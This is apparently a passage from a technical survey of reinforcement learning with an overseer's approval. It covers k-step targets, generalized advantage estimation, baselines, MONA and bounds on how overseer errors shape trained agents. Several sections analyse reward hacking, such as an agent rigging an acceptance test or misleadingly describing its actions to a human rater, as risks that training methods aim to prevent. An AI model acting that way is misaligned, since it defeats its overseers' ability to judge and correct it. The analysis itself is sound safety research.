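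The fraction is the mean squared error of $N$ complete returns, and $\varepsilon^2$ is that of the overseer. The mean squared error of the $k$-step target is a weighted average of the two, and $k$ changes only the weights. The best $k$ is therefore 1 if the overseer is more accurate than the returns, and as large as possible if it is less accurate. The best $k$ still rises with $N$, but in a single jump, at $N = v/\big((1-\gamma^2)\varepsilon^2\big)$. This is the crossover from the theory of a single action, with the variance of a long return written out. For $v = 1$ and the values above, the jump comes after about 21 episodes, whereas in the bound $k = 1$ stays best until about 4,600. The direction of the schedule, with $k$ rising as $N$ grows, is therefore much more trustworthy than the numbers in the table.

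An intermediate $k$ is useful when the overseer's error depends on the stage of the work. For example, an overseer may be poor at judging a plan but good at judging a half-built machine. It is then better to wait until the machine is half-built and use the overseer's judgment at that point, before luck in the later months adds variance.

### Weighting every length at once

The best $k$ depends on errors that nobody knows in advance, so a common solution is to use all the lengths together. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, do this for the advantage, the quantity that the policy gradient needs. Write $d_t$ for the temporal-difference error, $r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$. If we add up $k$ of these with the usual discounts, each $\hat V$ in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a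 minus, and cancels. What is left is the $k$-step target minus the estimate for the starting state:

$$\hat A_t^{(k)} = \sum_{l=0}^{k-1}\gamma^l d_{t+l} = G_t^{(k)} - \hat V(s_t)$$

Generalized advantage estimation averages these over all $k$, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ for each extra step:

$$\hat A_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\lambda^{k-1}\hat A_t^{(k)} = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\lambda)^l\, d_{t+l}$$

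The last expression follows from adding up the coefficients of $d_{t+l}$. This term appears in every $\hat A_t^{(k)}$ with $k > l$, and those estimates have a total weight of $(1-\lambda)(\lambda^l + \lambda^{l+1} + \dots) = \lambda^l$. Each of them discounts the term by $\gamma^l$, so its total coefficient is $(\gamma\lambda)^l$.

The estimate is the first temporal-difference error at $\lambda = 0$ and the realized return minus $\hat V(s_t)$ at $\lambda = 1$. For values in between, the average length is $1/(1-\lambda)$ steps, or 25 steps for $\lambda = 0.96$. If the episode ends sooner, the realized return gets much of the weight, because every $k$ that reaches or passes the end gives the same Monte Carlo target. With $\lambda = 0.96$ and ten rewards still to come, the realized return gets 69 per cent of the weight.

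Both $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ cut off the noise of the distant future, but they don't cost the same. Suppose $\hat V$ is exactly right. The first error $d_t$ then averages to the advantage of the action, and every later one averages to zero, since the policy's advantages in any state average to zero. Giving the later errors less weight removes noise and changes nothing else. If $\hat V$ is wrong by $e(s)$ in state $s$, the same sum gives

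$$\mathbb{E}[\hat A_t \mid s_t, a_t] = A^\pi(s_t,a_t) - e(s_t) + \gamma(1-\lambda)\sum_{l=0}^{\infty}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\mathbb{E}\big[e(s_{t+l+1}) \mid s_t,a_t\big]$$

The value and the advantage here are discounted. The term $-e(s_t)$ is the same for every action in the state, so it doesn't affect how the actions compare. The last term affects the comparison if some actions lead to states whose estimated values are too high and others don't. This term is zero when $\lambda = 1$ or when $e$ is zero everywhere.

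At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.96$, the weights in that last term add up to 0.80, compared with 0.99 at $\lambda = 0$. Raising $\lambda$ therefore does little to reduce the effect of an error that persists for the whole episode after an action, such as an overseer's dislike of everything the southern supplier handles. It does more to reduce the effect of errors in the states just after the action, because it moves the weight to later states, where the overseer's errors may be much the same whichever action came first.

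The discount adds bias even when the critic is perfect. Schulman and colleagues take the undiscounted sum of rewards as the true objective and use $\gamma$ to reduce variance. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1 at once and another earns 1.2 thirty steps later. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the second counts as only 0.89, so training favours the first, and neither more episodes nor a better critic will correct this. The bias is small when an action's effect on the rewards fades within about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. In their experiments the best $\lambda$ was much lower than the best $\gamma$, and they think this is probably because $\lambda$ adds far less bias than $\gamma$ when the critic is reasonably accurate.

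"High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation" also describes its method as a form of reward shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to each reward, where $\Phi$ is any score of states. In the discounted sum over an episode, these additions cancel except for $-\Phi(s_t)$, which does not depend on the action, so the discounted advantages stay the same. If $\Phi$ is $\hat V$, the shaped reward is $d_t$, and generalized advantage estimation is the sum of shaped rewards with the steeper discount $\gamma\lambda$. The first shaped reward includes the whole effect of an action, however delayed, if $\hat V$ is perfect, and most of the effect if $\hat V$ is good.

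Since the quantity that MONA maximizes can match the temporal-difference error on average, a MONA agent is close to one trained with $\lambda = 0$. A developer who worries about the overseer's errors could raise $\lambda$ so that real consequences correct some of them. But $\lambda$ also sets the optimization horizon. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.96$, an action's training score depends on roughly the next twenty steps, and a plan to rig the acceptance test may well fit into that many. Raising $\lambda$ therefore increases variance, as it does in ordinary reinforcement learning, and also removes some of the protection that was the reason for using approval.

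### Baselines and control variates

The estimate $\hat V$ appears twice in the temporal-difference error. In $\gamma\hat V(s_{t+1})$ it stands in for future rewards, so its errors bias the gradient. In $-\hat V(s_t)$ it is a baseline, a number subtracted from the return to reduce noise, and its errors affect only the gradient's variance. Farquhar, Whiteson and Foerster (2019) make the same distinction between baselines and critics that replace returns in *Loaded DiCE*.

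The proof is short. The policy gradient multiplies an estimate of the advantage by $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. A baseline $b(s)$ that doesn't depend on the action contributes

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

on average, because the probabilities always sum to 1.

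So an overseer's estimate of the state can serve as a baseline at no cost in bias, even if the estimate is bad. Take the supplier case again, with an agent that picks each supplier half the time and a single parameter (the log-odds of picking the northern one) that controls the choice. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is then $+0.5$ after a northern choice and $-0.5$ after a southern one. The true values are 0.9 and 0.6. For the gradient from a single project, the arithmetic gives:

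| What multiplies $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome alone | 0.075 | 0.182 |
| Outcome minus an accurate baseline of 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.041 |
| Outcome minus an overseer's baseline of 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.057 |
| Accurate values in place of the outcome, minus 0.75 | 0.075 | 0 |
| An overseer's values of 0.80 and 0.85 in place of the outcome, minus 0.75 | $-0.0125$ | 0.001 |

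The overseer who puts the chance of success at 0.5 greatly underestimates it, but still removes more than two thirds of the variance. In this example, any baseline between 0 and 1.5 is better than none. The overseer in the last row gives a much less noisy gradient, but it points the wrong way, towards the southern supplier. Schulman and colleagues regard bias as more dangerous than variance because it can leave training at a poor policy no matter how much data is used.

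The baseline may depend on everything up to the moment of the decision, but not on the decision or what follows. An overseer therefore has to score the situation before the agent acts. Developers who use a learned critic can violate a version of this condition by fitting the critic to the new episodes before updating the policy. In the extreme case, the critic would fit those episodes so closely that every temporal-difference error would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing. Schulman and colleagues therefore update the policy with the old critic before fitting the critic to the new episodes.

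A baseline also can't do everything approval does. It removes only the noise that comes from ignoring how good the situation was to begin with. The flood in month eight still affects the outcome, so the variance in the table is 0.041 with an accurate baseline and zero with accurate values. Because the agent still learns from outcomes, a baseline doesn't protect against reward hacking.

A control variate is the general form of this technique. Suppose we want the mean of $X$ and can also observe a variable $Y$ correlated with $X$ whose mean is known to be zero. Then $X + cY$ has the same mean as $X$ for any constant $c$. Choosing $c = -\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)/\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ minimizes the variance, reducing it by a fraction equal to the squared correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 removes a quarter of it. Pan and Schölkopf note that estimating $c$ from the same data usually adds a small bias, but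 this bias shrinks like $1/n$ for $n$ samples, faster than the random error, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

Pan and Schölkopf use the advantage of each later action as the control variate. Under the agent's own policy, the advantages in any state average to zero, so subtracting them from the return does not bias it. If the environment is deterministic, the subtraction removes all the variance of the return. The true advantages are usually unknown, but Pan and Schölkopf show that Direct Advantage Estimation in effect learns them by regression while it estimates the value. With the best coefficients, their bound on the method's long-run variance is tighter than the one they prove for temporal-difference learning.

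The subtracted numbers need not be correct advantages. Any function of state and action works if it averages to zero over the policy's choices. An overseer's ratings of the agent's later actions could therefore make returns less noisy without adding any bias, even if the overseer holds grudges, though none of these papers draws this conclusion. To judge the choice of supplier, the developer would take the outcome and subtract the overseer's rating of the installer chosen in month five, measured from the policy's average rating in that state. To find that average, the overseer must also rate installers the agent did not choose. Rating one alternative drawn at random from the policy is enough to keep the mean right, but it adds some noise. The ratings must again come before the consequences, and if they are bad enough they will increase the variance.

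The gain from this depends on where the noise comes from. Suppose the installer raises or lowers the chance of success by five percentage points. Perfect ratings of installers would then remove only 0.0025 of an outcome variance of 0.09, which is hardly worth the overseer's time. When a language model reasons in text, by contrast, all the variance comes from the model's own choices, so accurate ratings could in principle remove nearly all of it.

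### Where a critic's low variance comes from

A critic learns from the same noisy rewards as Monte Carlo learning, but its variance is lower because it pools the episodes that pass through shared states. In *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, Cheikhi and Russo (2023) calculate how much this pooling helps in the simplest setting, with a fixed batch of independent episodes, a finite number of states and a separate value for each state.

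In one example, a shop tests 100 versions of a web page. Each visitor sees one version at random, a few click through to the checkout, and a few of those buy. Monte Carlo learning scores each version by the share of its own visitors who bought something. Temporal-difference learning multiplies the version's click rate by the purchase rate at the checkout, which it estimates from the visitors to all 100 versions. With invented rates of 10 per cent for clicks and 5 per cent for purchases at the checkout, temporal-difference learning's mean squared error is about 18 times smaller than Monte Carlo learning's.

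Cheikhi and Russo prove that, as the number of episodes grows, the ratio of temporal-difference learning's mean squared error to Monte Carlo's approaches what they call the inverse trajectory pooling coefficient. For a given state, this coefficient is a weighted average over later states of the share of each later state's visits that come from episodes that passed through the given state. Later states get more weight if those episodes visit them often and if they add a lot of noise. At the checkout, the share is 1 in 100. If no other episodes reach the later states, the coefficient is 1 and temporal-difference learning is no better than Monte Carlo.

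The advantage of temporal-difference learning over Monte Carlo is often larger when estimating the difference in value between two actions than when estimating a single value. The error of the Monte Carlo comparison generally grows with the length of the episode. With temporal-difference learning, the bound on the error grows only with the crossing time, which is roughly the number of steps before episodes that started differently reach a common state. From that state on, the learner uses the same estimate for both episodes, so any error in it cancels. In one simulation with 120 steps and five possible states at each step, temporal-difference learning reduced the error about fivefold for a single value and up to a hundredfold for a difference.

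The errors also cancel for an overseer. If two actions lead to the same mix of states after $k$ steps, an overseer who scores those states adds the same error to both $k$-step targets, so the comparison is unbiased however wrong the scores are. Waiting longer would only add noise. This is useful when actions differ in the rewards they earn along the way, as with two routes to the same finished prototype. It doesn't help with the choice of supplier, because one project contains the northern supplier's part and the other the southern supplier's, so they never reach a common state.

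All of this assumes that a state contains everything that matters for the future. If visitors who saw a misleading page are less likely to buy once they reach the checkout, pooling them with everyone else gives a biased estimate. The shop could remove this bias by treating "checkout after page 17" as a separate state, but it would then no longer pool those visitors with the others. Cheikhi and Russo leave open how to balance reducing bias against pooling data.

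Pan and Schölkopf study learning in phases, as Kearns and Singh did, again with a fixed policy and a separate value for each state. They prove that after many phases, for any $k$, the variance of the temporal-difference estimate is at most that of a Monte Carlo estimate from one phase's episodes. The average of the estimate also converges to the true value, so in the long run a critic of this kind has lower variance without added bias. Because the temporal-difference learner has seen many phases of data by then, they also prove a result for equal amounts of data. Several phases of short targets give no more variance than one phase of long targets whose length is the sum of the short ones.

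Pooling again explains this. The learner averages many partly independent estimates when a state's episodes lead to many different states, but copies one noisy estimate when they all lead to the same state. Pan and Schölkopf demonstrate this on a ring of eight states. When the agent always moved on to the next state, temporal-difference learning ended up with the same error as Monte Carlo for $k = 4$, 16 and 64, although Kearns and Singh's bound predicts a larger error for larger $k$. When the agent instead stayed where it was a quarter of the time, the extra randomness reduced the error, and smaller values of $k$ did better in the long run, as the bound predicts. It is unclear how far the results hold when the data come from one continuous run, as they often do in practice.

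Neither theorem applies to an overseer, because both concern an estimate that the learner computes from the agent's own episodes and that becomes correct with enough of them. An overseer's scores are steady because they draw on experience from outside the training data, and the mathematics does not guarantee that this experience applies to the task. The experience can, however, supply pooling that the episodes lack. When a language model writes an answer, the state is the whole text so far, so two answers that differ in their first word never share a state again. In a table of such states, the pooling coefficient is 1 and a critic offers no improvement over Monte Carlo returns. Any gain has to come from recognizing that two different texts are in much the same position. A neural network may learn to do this from the returns, and an overseer who has read many similar drafts may be able to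 do it from the start.

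## Theory of how an overseer's errors affect the trained agent

A wrong rating does harm only if it changes what the agent does. The overseer who overrated both A and B by 0.08 caused no loss, because they still rated A higher. The overseer who favoured B caused a loss of 0.10 at that one decision, and an agent that faces a similar decision every month would lose again every month. The total loss depends on how often such mistakes recur, and on how many steps of real reward the training counts before relying on the overseer's judgment.

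### Approval as one step of policy improvement

A MONA agent picks, in every state, the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove two results about this rule. In both, the approval of an action equals the expected return from the next state onward if some policy $\mu$ takes over there:

$$r^A(s,a) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^\mu(s')\big] \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi(s) = \arg\max_a\big[\,r^I(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^\mu(s')]\,\big] = \arg\max_a Q^\mu(s,a)$$

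If $\mu$ is the optimal policy, the agent's policy is optimal too, so with perfect approval an agent that optimizes a single step does as well as one that optimizes the whole episode. If $\mu$ is the policy of an imperfect expert, the agent's expected return from every state is at least as high as the expert's.

Both results are cases of the policy improvement theorem, which is standard in reinforcement learning. The agent's action is, by construction, at least as good as the expert's when the expert takes over afterwards, so $V^\mu(s) \le Q^\mu(s, \pi(s))$. The right-hand side contains the expert's value at the next state, and the same inequality applies there. Letting the agent act for one more step each time gives

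$$V^\mu(s_t) \le \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_t + \gamma V^\mu(s_{t+1})\big] \le \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 V^\mu(s_{t+2})\big] \le \dots \le V^\pi(s_t)$$

When $\mu$ is already optimal there is nothing left to gain, so every inequality becomes an equality.

Farquhar and colleagues describe this as a one-step improvement over the expert, whereas an agent that merely imitates the expert makes no improvement. One step can fall well short of the best policy. Suppose the chance that the engineering project succeeds depends on both the supplier and the installer (the figures are invented):

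| | Usual installer | Specialist installer |
|---|---|---|
| Northern supplier | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Southern supplier | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The expert always picks the southern supplier and the usual installer, and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. When the expert rates the suppliers, they assume they will hire the usual installer afterwards, so they give the southern supplier 0.60 and the northern one 0.50. The agent therefore picks the southern supplier. Later the expert rates the specialist above the usual installer, so the agent hires the specialist and succeeds 65 per cent of the time. The agent does better than the expert but misses the best combination, which is the northern supplier with the specialist. The northern supplier is the better choice only if the agent also hires the specialist.

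In a second round, the expert would rate the suppliers on the assumption that the agent will hire the specialist. The northern supplier would get 0.90 and the southern one 0.65, so the agent would choose the northern one. Alternating between evaluating a policy and improving it is called policy iteration, and it reaches the optimum in any finite problem if every evaluation is exact. But with each round, the overseer has to predict the behavior of an agent that acts less like the overseer.

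In these theorems, "optimal" means optimal for the measured reward. If the agent can rig the acceptance test, the optimal policy rigs it, and an overseer who predicted measured returns perfectly would approve of the actions that prepare for this. Farquhar and colleagues warn of a similar problem when an overseer delegates the prediction to a prediction market. Traders may foresee that a reward hack will succeed and bid up the action that sets it up, and the overseer would then reward the hack without knowing about it. Some of an overseer's departures from the measured value are therefore the reason to use an overseer, but the bounds that follow count all departures as errors.

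### How much an error of a given size can cost

Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, study an agent that learns with the help of an imperfect estimate $\hat V$ of future returns, such as one fitted to an expert's demonstrations. They assume that $\hat V$ differs from the optimal policy's value by about $\varepsilon$ in every state. An expert who predicts their own results perfectly can therefore still have a large $\varepsilon$. In the installer example, the expert puts the northern supplier at 0.50, but the best continuation from there would succeed 90 per cent of the time.

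At a single decision, two errors can combine. The overseer may overrate the state that follows a bad action by $\varepsilon$ and underrate the state that follows a good one by $\varepsilon$, so the agent may accept an action that is up to $2\gamma\varepsilon$ worse than the best. If this happens at every step, the losses add up to

$$2\gamma\varepsilon\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon$$

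Sun and colleagues prove that a loss of this order can occur. Their example is abstract, but it could describe a workshop that the agent leaves either tidy or untidy at the end of each month. A month that starts untidy costs 1 and a month that starts tidy costs 0, so the best policy is to tidy up every month. The overseer estimates the future cost at just over 0.5 for a tidy workshop and just under 0.5 for an untidy one. The true costs under the best policy are 0 and 1, so each estimate is off by only a little more than 0.5, but together they make the untidy workshop look better. The agent therefore leaves the workshop untidy every month. If the first month starts tidy, the agent's total discounted cost at $\gamma = 0.9$ is $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$, compared with 0 under the best policy. This loss is about 18 times the overseer's error, which matches the formula.

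Now let the agent optimize $k$ real rewards followed by the overseer's estimate, the same quantity as the $k$-step target. The overseer's error now enters only once every $k$ steps, and $k$ steps of discounting have shrunk it by then:

$$2\gamma^k\varepsilon\,(1 + \gamma^k + \gamma^{2k} + \dots) = \frac{2\gamma^k}{1-\gamma^k}\,\varepsilon$$

Without the constant 2, the factor multiplying $\varepsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.9$ is 9 for $k = 1$ and about 0.54 for $k = 10$, a seventeenfold reduction. The error in a single ten-step target shrinks only to 35 per cent of the overseer's original error, and the rest of the reduction comes from consulting the overseer less often.

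The proof assumes that a single policy is best over the next $k$ steps from every state. This is rarely exactly true, because the best action usually depends on how many of the $k$ steps remain. The bound still holds for an agent that plans $k$ steps, carries out the whole plan and then plans again. An agent that replans at every step never completes a plan, and a similar argument gives it a factor of $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$, or about 3.5 at $k = 10$. This is still well below 9, but much larger than 0.54.

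These bounds also assume that the agent finds the best policy for its objective. Sun and colleagues point out that finding it gets harder as $k$ grows, because the returns are noisier and it is less clear which action caused which reward.

### MONA with a longer horizon

Farquhar and colleagues propose a version of MONA that takes advantage of a longer horizon. The agent maximizes the rewards up to $M$ steps ahead, plus the approval of the action after that:

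$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{i=0}^{M}\gamma^{i}\, r^I(s_{t+i},a_{t+i}) + r^A(s_{t+M+1},a_{t+M+1})\right]$$

Apart from small differences in how the steps are counted, this is Sun and colleagues' setup, in which real rewards are followed by a judgment of the rest. Lowering the discount factor would also shorten the horizon, but by gradually reducing the weight of later rewards. Here, nearby rewards keep nearly their full weight, and the objective excludes rewards beyond the limit.

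Distant rewards can still affect the agent indirectly. The agent's score for an action in month two depends on what it will do in month three, and it chooses that later action by taking into account rewards in the months that follow. Farquhar and colleagues expect this indirect effect to be less harmful than optimizing distant rewards directly, but say that its consequences are hard to predict.

Farquhar and colleagues treat it as a rule of thumb that a larger $M$ earns more reward at a greater risk of reward hacking, and they give a counterexample. The agent makes a single choice between an upper and a lower path, each three steps long. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the upper path and earns 91 in total, while an agent that looks two steps ahead takes the lower path and earns $-91$. Rewards of 1, $-10$ and 100 on the upper path and $-1$, 10 and $-100$ on the lower one would produce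 these results. The first agent compares 1 with $-1$ and happens to choose the better path, while the second compares $-9$ with 9 and chooses the worse one. The example is consistent with the bound from Sun and colleagues, which limits the worst-case loss but allows the actual loss to rise as the horizon grows.

There is no proof that a short horizon rules out long reward hacks, because an agent can also begin one by accident. An agent that looks $M$ steps ahead might take the first steps of a longer hack because they pay well on their own, and later be close enough to complete it. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for such hacks, since a hack that looks good from start to finish is hard to find by chance.

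### Moving gradually from the overseer to returns

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, replace the sharp cut after $k$ steps with a gradual one. They start from a heuristic $h(s)$, a guess at the optimal value of each state that the agent receives before training starts. They then change both the reward and the discount, using a mixing coefficient $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

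$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1-\lambda)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')], \qquad \tilde\gamma = \lambda\gamma$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the agent optimizes one step and relies on the heuristic for everything else. At $\lambda = 1$ the heuristic disappears and the agent faces the original problem. For $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the expected return in the modified problem equals the average of $k$-step targets used in generalized advantage estimation, with $h$ in place of the critic. So $\lambda$ has its usual meaning, but it now determines the agent's objective as well as how training estimates it.

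Cheng and colleagues split the gap between the optimal policy and the learned one into two parts:

$$V^*(s_0) - V^\pi(s_0) = \text{regret} + \text{bias}$$

The regret is the loss from solving the modified problem imperfectly. A low $\lambda$ shortens the horizon, so the agent needs less data and the regret stays small even with few episodes. The bias is the loss that would remain even if the agent solved the modified problem perfectly, because that problem differs from the original. If the heuristic equals the optimal value, there is no bias at any $\lambda$. Adding the same constant to the heuristic in every state changes neither the regret nor the bias, just as an error shared by all actions does not affect the choice between them.

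Sun and colleagues' argument carries over to this setting with little change. For an agent that solves the modified problem perfectly, it limits the loss to

$$\frac{2\gamma(1-\lambda)}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon$$

Neither paper states this version of the bound. It equals the earlier one-step bound at $\lambda = 0$ and decreases linearly to zero at $\lambda = 1$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.9 reduces the factor, excluding the constant 2, from 9 to 0.9.

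Since the regret shrinks with data and the bias does not, Cheng and colleagues raise $\lambda$ during training, so the agent relies first on the heuristic and later on its own returns. This is the direction the error bounds favoured for an overseer who never changes, and the opposite of the schedule for a critic that learns. However, a developer who uses approval to prevent reward hacking can't raise $\lambda$ all the way to 1, because that would restore ordinary reinforcement learning with all its incentives.

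A small example in the paper shows that the best policy does not always provide the most useful heuristic. The agent moves left or right along a row of ten states, starting near the left end. A small reward lies close by on the left, while going right brings a penalty at first but more reward in the long run. Cheng and colleagues tried two heuristics: the value function of a short-sighted policy that takes the nearby reward, and that of a policy that moves at random. The random policy gets less reward from the starting state, but its values rise and fall along the row in the same way as the optimal ones. With the random policy's values, the agent found the optimal policy at $\lambda = 0.5$. With the short-sighted policy's values, it would need a $\lambda$ closer to 1.

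By the same logic, an overseer who underrates every project may guide an agent better than a successful overseer who misjudges certain kinds of project.

### Why training finds the overrated actions

Bounds based on the largest error in any state can look too pessimistic, since an overseer may be badly wrong only in rare cases. Training tends to make those cases common. Suppose the agent has quotes from a thousand suppliers. For 999 of them the chance of success is 0.6, and the overseer rates them at exactly 0.6. The last supplier has a forged safety certificate that the overseer can't recognize, so the overseer gives it 0.7 although its true value is 0.1. The overseer's average error over all the suppliers is 0.0006. An untrained agent that picks at random will run into the forger once in a thousand projects. A fully trained agent picks the forger every time, and loses 0.5 on each project.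 (The numbers here and in the next example are invented.)

The effect can occur without forgery or any single large mistake. Suppose the options' true values and the overseer's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The errors average zero, and their typical size is 0.04. If the agent takes the highest-rated of a hundred options, the overseer will expect it to be 0.18 better than average. Half of that advantage is real, and the other 0.09 is overrating, more than twice the typical size of the overseer's errors. With ten options, the real advantage and the overrating would each be about 0.05, so searching through more options finds better actions but also increases the overrating.

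In Cheng and colleagues' upper bound on the bias, underrating matters in the states that the optimal policy would visit, because it can steer the agent away from them, while overrating matters in the states that the agent's own policy visits. Training changes the policy, and therefore which of the overseer's errors matter. It also moves the agent towards states that the overseer rates too highly. Testing the overseer on the untrained agent's behaviour can therefore miss the errors that cause most of the harm.

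Outcomes are subject to the same selection at first. If the agent tries a hundred suppliers once each and then favours those that succeeded, many of them will have been lucky. But the agent will work with its favourites again, and the next few projects will show whether their success was luck. By contrast, an overseer who overrates a supplier will give it the same high rating each time.

A one-step agent may also have a reason to cause overseer errors in its favour. Farquhar and colleagues analyze this with a causal influence diagram, a graph of which quantities in a decision problem affect which others. An agent has an incentive to control any quantity that lies on a path from its action to something it is optimizing. For an ordinary agent, these quantities include every later state and reward, while for a MONA agent they include only the current step's state, reward and approval. Training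 therefore gives a MONA agent no reason to set up a hack for later, but the agent still has a reason to make its current action look better than it is, for example by describing it misleadingly to a human rater.

One remedy is to make the overseer cautious. Cheng and colleagues call a heuristic "improvable" if in every state there is at least one action for which

$$r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')] \ge h(s)$$

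so that the heuristic never gives a state more credit than some action there can justify, judged by the heuristic's own values for the states that follow. They prove that the overrating part of the bias then disappears. The true value function of any real policy meets this condition, and so does the approval of an expert who accurately predicts how they themselves would finish the task. A human overseer might approximate the condition by giving low ratings to plans they can't follow. The cost is the other part of the bias, because the overseer will then underrate moves that are both unfamiliar and excellent, such as AlphaGo's.

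### What happens when approval is added up like a reward

So far the agent has used approval only once, to stand for everything beyond its horizon. If a developer instead treats the approval of every step as an ordinary reward and trains the agent to maximize the total, this goes wrong even if the approval is perfectly accurate.

Suppose a project brings a single reward of 1 after $n$ steps, and that the overseer's approval of each earlier action is the discounted value of the reward still to come. The reward itself contributes $\gamma^n$ to the total. The approval at each of the $n$ earlier steps contributes another $\gamma^n$, because the discount up to that step and the discount from there to the reward multiply to the same amount. The total is

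$$(n+1)\,\gamma^n$$

so training counts the reward $n+1$ times. At $\gamma = 0.9$ an immediate reward is worth 1 and the same reward nine steps later is worth 3.9, although its correct discounted value is 0.39. An agent that can choose when to finish will wait eight or nine steps, collecting approval for being about to finish. Without discounting it would put off the end for as long as it could.

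*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how bad the result can be, using an example with a common state, an intermediate state and a goal state. In the common and intermediate states, the agent can choose to stay or move. The common state earns nothing, and each attempt to move out of it succeeds with a small probability $p$. A successful move leads to the intermediate state, which earns $-1$ per step and is useful only because it leads to the goal. The goal earns a large reward $\mathcal{R}$, after which the agent returns to the common state. The aim is the highest average reward per step, and when $\mathcal{R}$ is large the best policy is always to move.

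With $p = 1/15$ and $\mathcal{R} = 20$, one round takes 17 steps on average and earns 19, or about 1.1 per step. Taking the value of the common state as zero, the value of the intermediate state is 16.8 and that of the goal is 18.9. (These values and the comparison below follow from the paper's set-up but are not in the paper.)

| | Always move | Stay in the intermediate state |
|---|---|---|
| True reward per step | 1.1 | $-1$ |
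| Reward per step if values count as rewards | 2.1 | 16.8 |

An agent that receives the values as rewards goes to the intermediate state and stays there. Its actual reward is then $-1$ per step, the worst average that any policy can produce. But the same values lead to the best policy if the agent optimizes them one step at a time. From the intermediate state, moving on has a value of 18.9 and staying has a value of 16.8, so the agent moves on. This is why MONA combines far-sighted approval with a one-step horizon. A developer who extends the horizon but still rewards the agent with approval at every step can make the agent much worse.

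A partial mixture is enough to cause the failure. Marklund and colleagues consider a reward of the form $(1-\beta)\,r + \beta V^*$, where $\beta$ is the share of value mixed into the reward. For the numbers above, the agent gets stuck once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.13. They prove that for any fixed $\beta > 0$, the agent gets stuck when $\mathcal{R}$ is large enough and $p$ is small enough. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, but they expect similar trouble wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some promising but unrewarding state is easy to stay in.

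A learned reward function can include value without anyone intending it. A common way to learn a reward function is to show people pairs of short clips of behaviour and ask which they prefer. The standard method assumes people choose the clip with more reward. But a person who thinks ahead will also take into account how promising the position is at the end of each clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way, and each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, the standard method with unlimited data recovers the value function plus a constant. With longer clips, it recovers some mixture of reward and value.

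In his lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) describes a case from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, which he credits to 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. People preferred clips in which the player got closer to the key, and the trained agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stopped there. Van Roy suggests fitting a model in which people's choices depend on both the reward in the clip and the value of its last state, so that training can separate the two.

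### Step scores that leave the best policy unchanged

Rewarding only the change in the overseer's estimate provides approval at every step without counting anything twice. This is potential-based reward shaping again, with the overseer's estimate of a state as the potential $\Phi$ and a score of $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ for each step. An agent that lingers in a promising state then receives a small penalty of $(1-\gamma)\Phi$ per step.

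Because these scores cancel over a full episode, shaping leaves the optimal policy the same however wrong $\Phi$ may be, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. If the agent optimizes only $k$ steps of the shaped reward, the estimate for the state it reaches does not cancel:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i\big[r_{t+i} + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+i+1}) - \Phi(s_{t+i})\big] = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^k\Phi(s_{t+k}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

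The overseer's errors affect the agent's behaviour through the term $\gamma^k\Phi(s_{t+k})$, which the agent can influence. The same step scores are therefore harmless under full-horizon training but decisive under one-step training.

Full-horizon shaping preserves the optimal policy for the measured reward, so it also preserves the incentive to hack that reward. It may not save much data either. Cheng and colleagues point out that with a perfect $\Phi$ the agent could act on the next shaped reward alone, but a learning algorithm with the original discount lacks this information and still estimates the distant consequences of each action.

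Wu, Wang and Yao (*What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, October 2026) give two conditions for the cancellation. The discount in the shaping term must match the discount in the return, and the potential must be zero when the episode ends. If the developer leaves $\gamma$ out of the shaping term but still discounts the return at 0.9, the agent's total includes a tenth of $\Phi$ for each step it spends in a promising state, which is a mild form of the double counting above. If a project is unfinished at its deadline but keeps its last rating of 0.9, the agent still gets credit for success.

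Wu and colleagues also give a general condition under which every policy that maximizes the total of step scores is also best for the final outcome. This holds if and only if, at every point in the episode, every action that can lead to the highest total is also among the best for the outcome. A tie between a right and a wrong action is enough to break the condition, because the agent may choose the wrong one.

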